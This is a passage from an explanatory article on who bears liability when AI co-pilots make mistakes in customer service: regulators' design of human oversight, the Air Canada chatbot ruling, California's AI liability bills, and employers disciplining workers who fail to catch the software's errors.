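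Crootof and colleagues point to industries where regulators already design the human role, including nuclear power, railways and medical devices. American reactor operators, for example, need a licence, and regulators set requirements for their training and control rooms. Similar rules for call centres could limit how many chats a worker handles at once, require the screen to show where each date came from, or exclude the time she spends checking from her targets.

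The cost of regulating refunds as strictly as nuclear reactors would be hard to justify for most calls. But Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act already apply a mild form of the idea to worker scoring, since they place duties on the developer and the employer as well as the reviewer. Green's objection remains a good test of such rules, because an employer could satisfy them on paper with a training certificate and an override button without anyone knowing how many wrong scores the manager let through.

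### What the company owes the caller

The refund customer has a contract with the retailer, which promised to accept returns within 30 days of delivery. If the retailer wrongly refuses the refund, it owes him £60 whether the mistake began with the speech recognition, the co-pilot or the worker, and he doesn't have to find out which.

Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for their software's mistakes. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible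 for its own actions. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but a company would have even more trouble denying responsibility for an answer its employee gave.

California already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have prevented developers and users of clinical software from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the original fault and the harm. The union National Nurses United said the bill would stop AI companies and their customers from easily evading accountability.

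Because of the veto, a defendant can still try that argument, which turns Elish's crumple zone into a legal defence. It may fail, because courts are usually reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and it is easy to foresee that a hurried nurse will trust the software her employer gave her. The bill would still have let defendants present other evidence about who was at fault, so it would not have made developers liable for every error.

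Liability to callers gives a company little incentive to prevent mistakes when each loss is small. If a retailer wrongly refuses £60 refunds and one in 20 of those customers pursues the matter, it pays out an average of £3 per wrong refusal. The other 19 are also entitled to their money but will probably never claim it.

### What the company can do to the worker

A company that compensates a customer can still blame the worker. The retailer can refund the £60 and then discipline the worker for sending the refusal without checking it. The company's legal relationship with the caller is separate from its relationship with the worker, so a rule that makes it answer to the caller does not by itself protect the worker.

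English law allows an employer, in principle, to recover its loss from a careless employee. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1957, in a case about a lorry driver who had injured his father at work. Employers rarely do this, and a worker is more likely to get a warning or a lower score. If the call centre is outsourced, the retailer may charge the contractor for the mistake under their agreement, and the contractor may then look for the worker who made it.

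The worker's protection depends on employment law, her contract and any union agreement. In California, SB 947 would help her if the case against her rested primarily on an automated score, but not if it began when the customer complained and a manager read the transcript. The vendor's instruction that workers must review every suggestion would probably count against her, because the company could say she had a duty to check.

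A fair disciplinary process would consider whether she could have checked the courier's record. If it was one click away and she had time to open it, the company has a reasonable complaint. If the screen showed only the wrong date, or a six-minute limit left her no time to search, the company would be disciplining her for a fault in its own system.

When a worker correctly overrides the co-pilot, the customer gets his money, so he has nothing to complain about and the case doesn't reach a court. If the software still gives her a low score for the call, she has to contest it herself, and the law gives her little help unless the score is part of a dismissal or disciplinary case.
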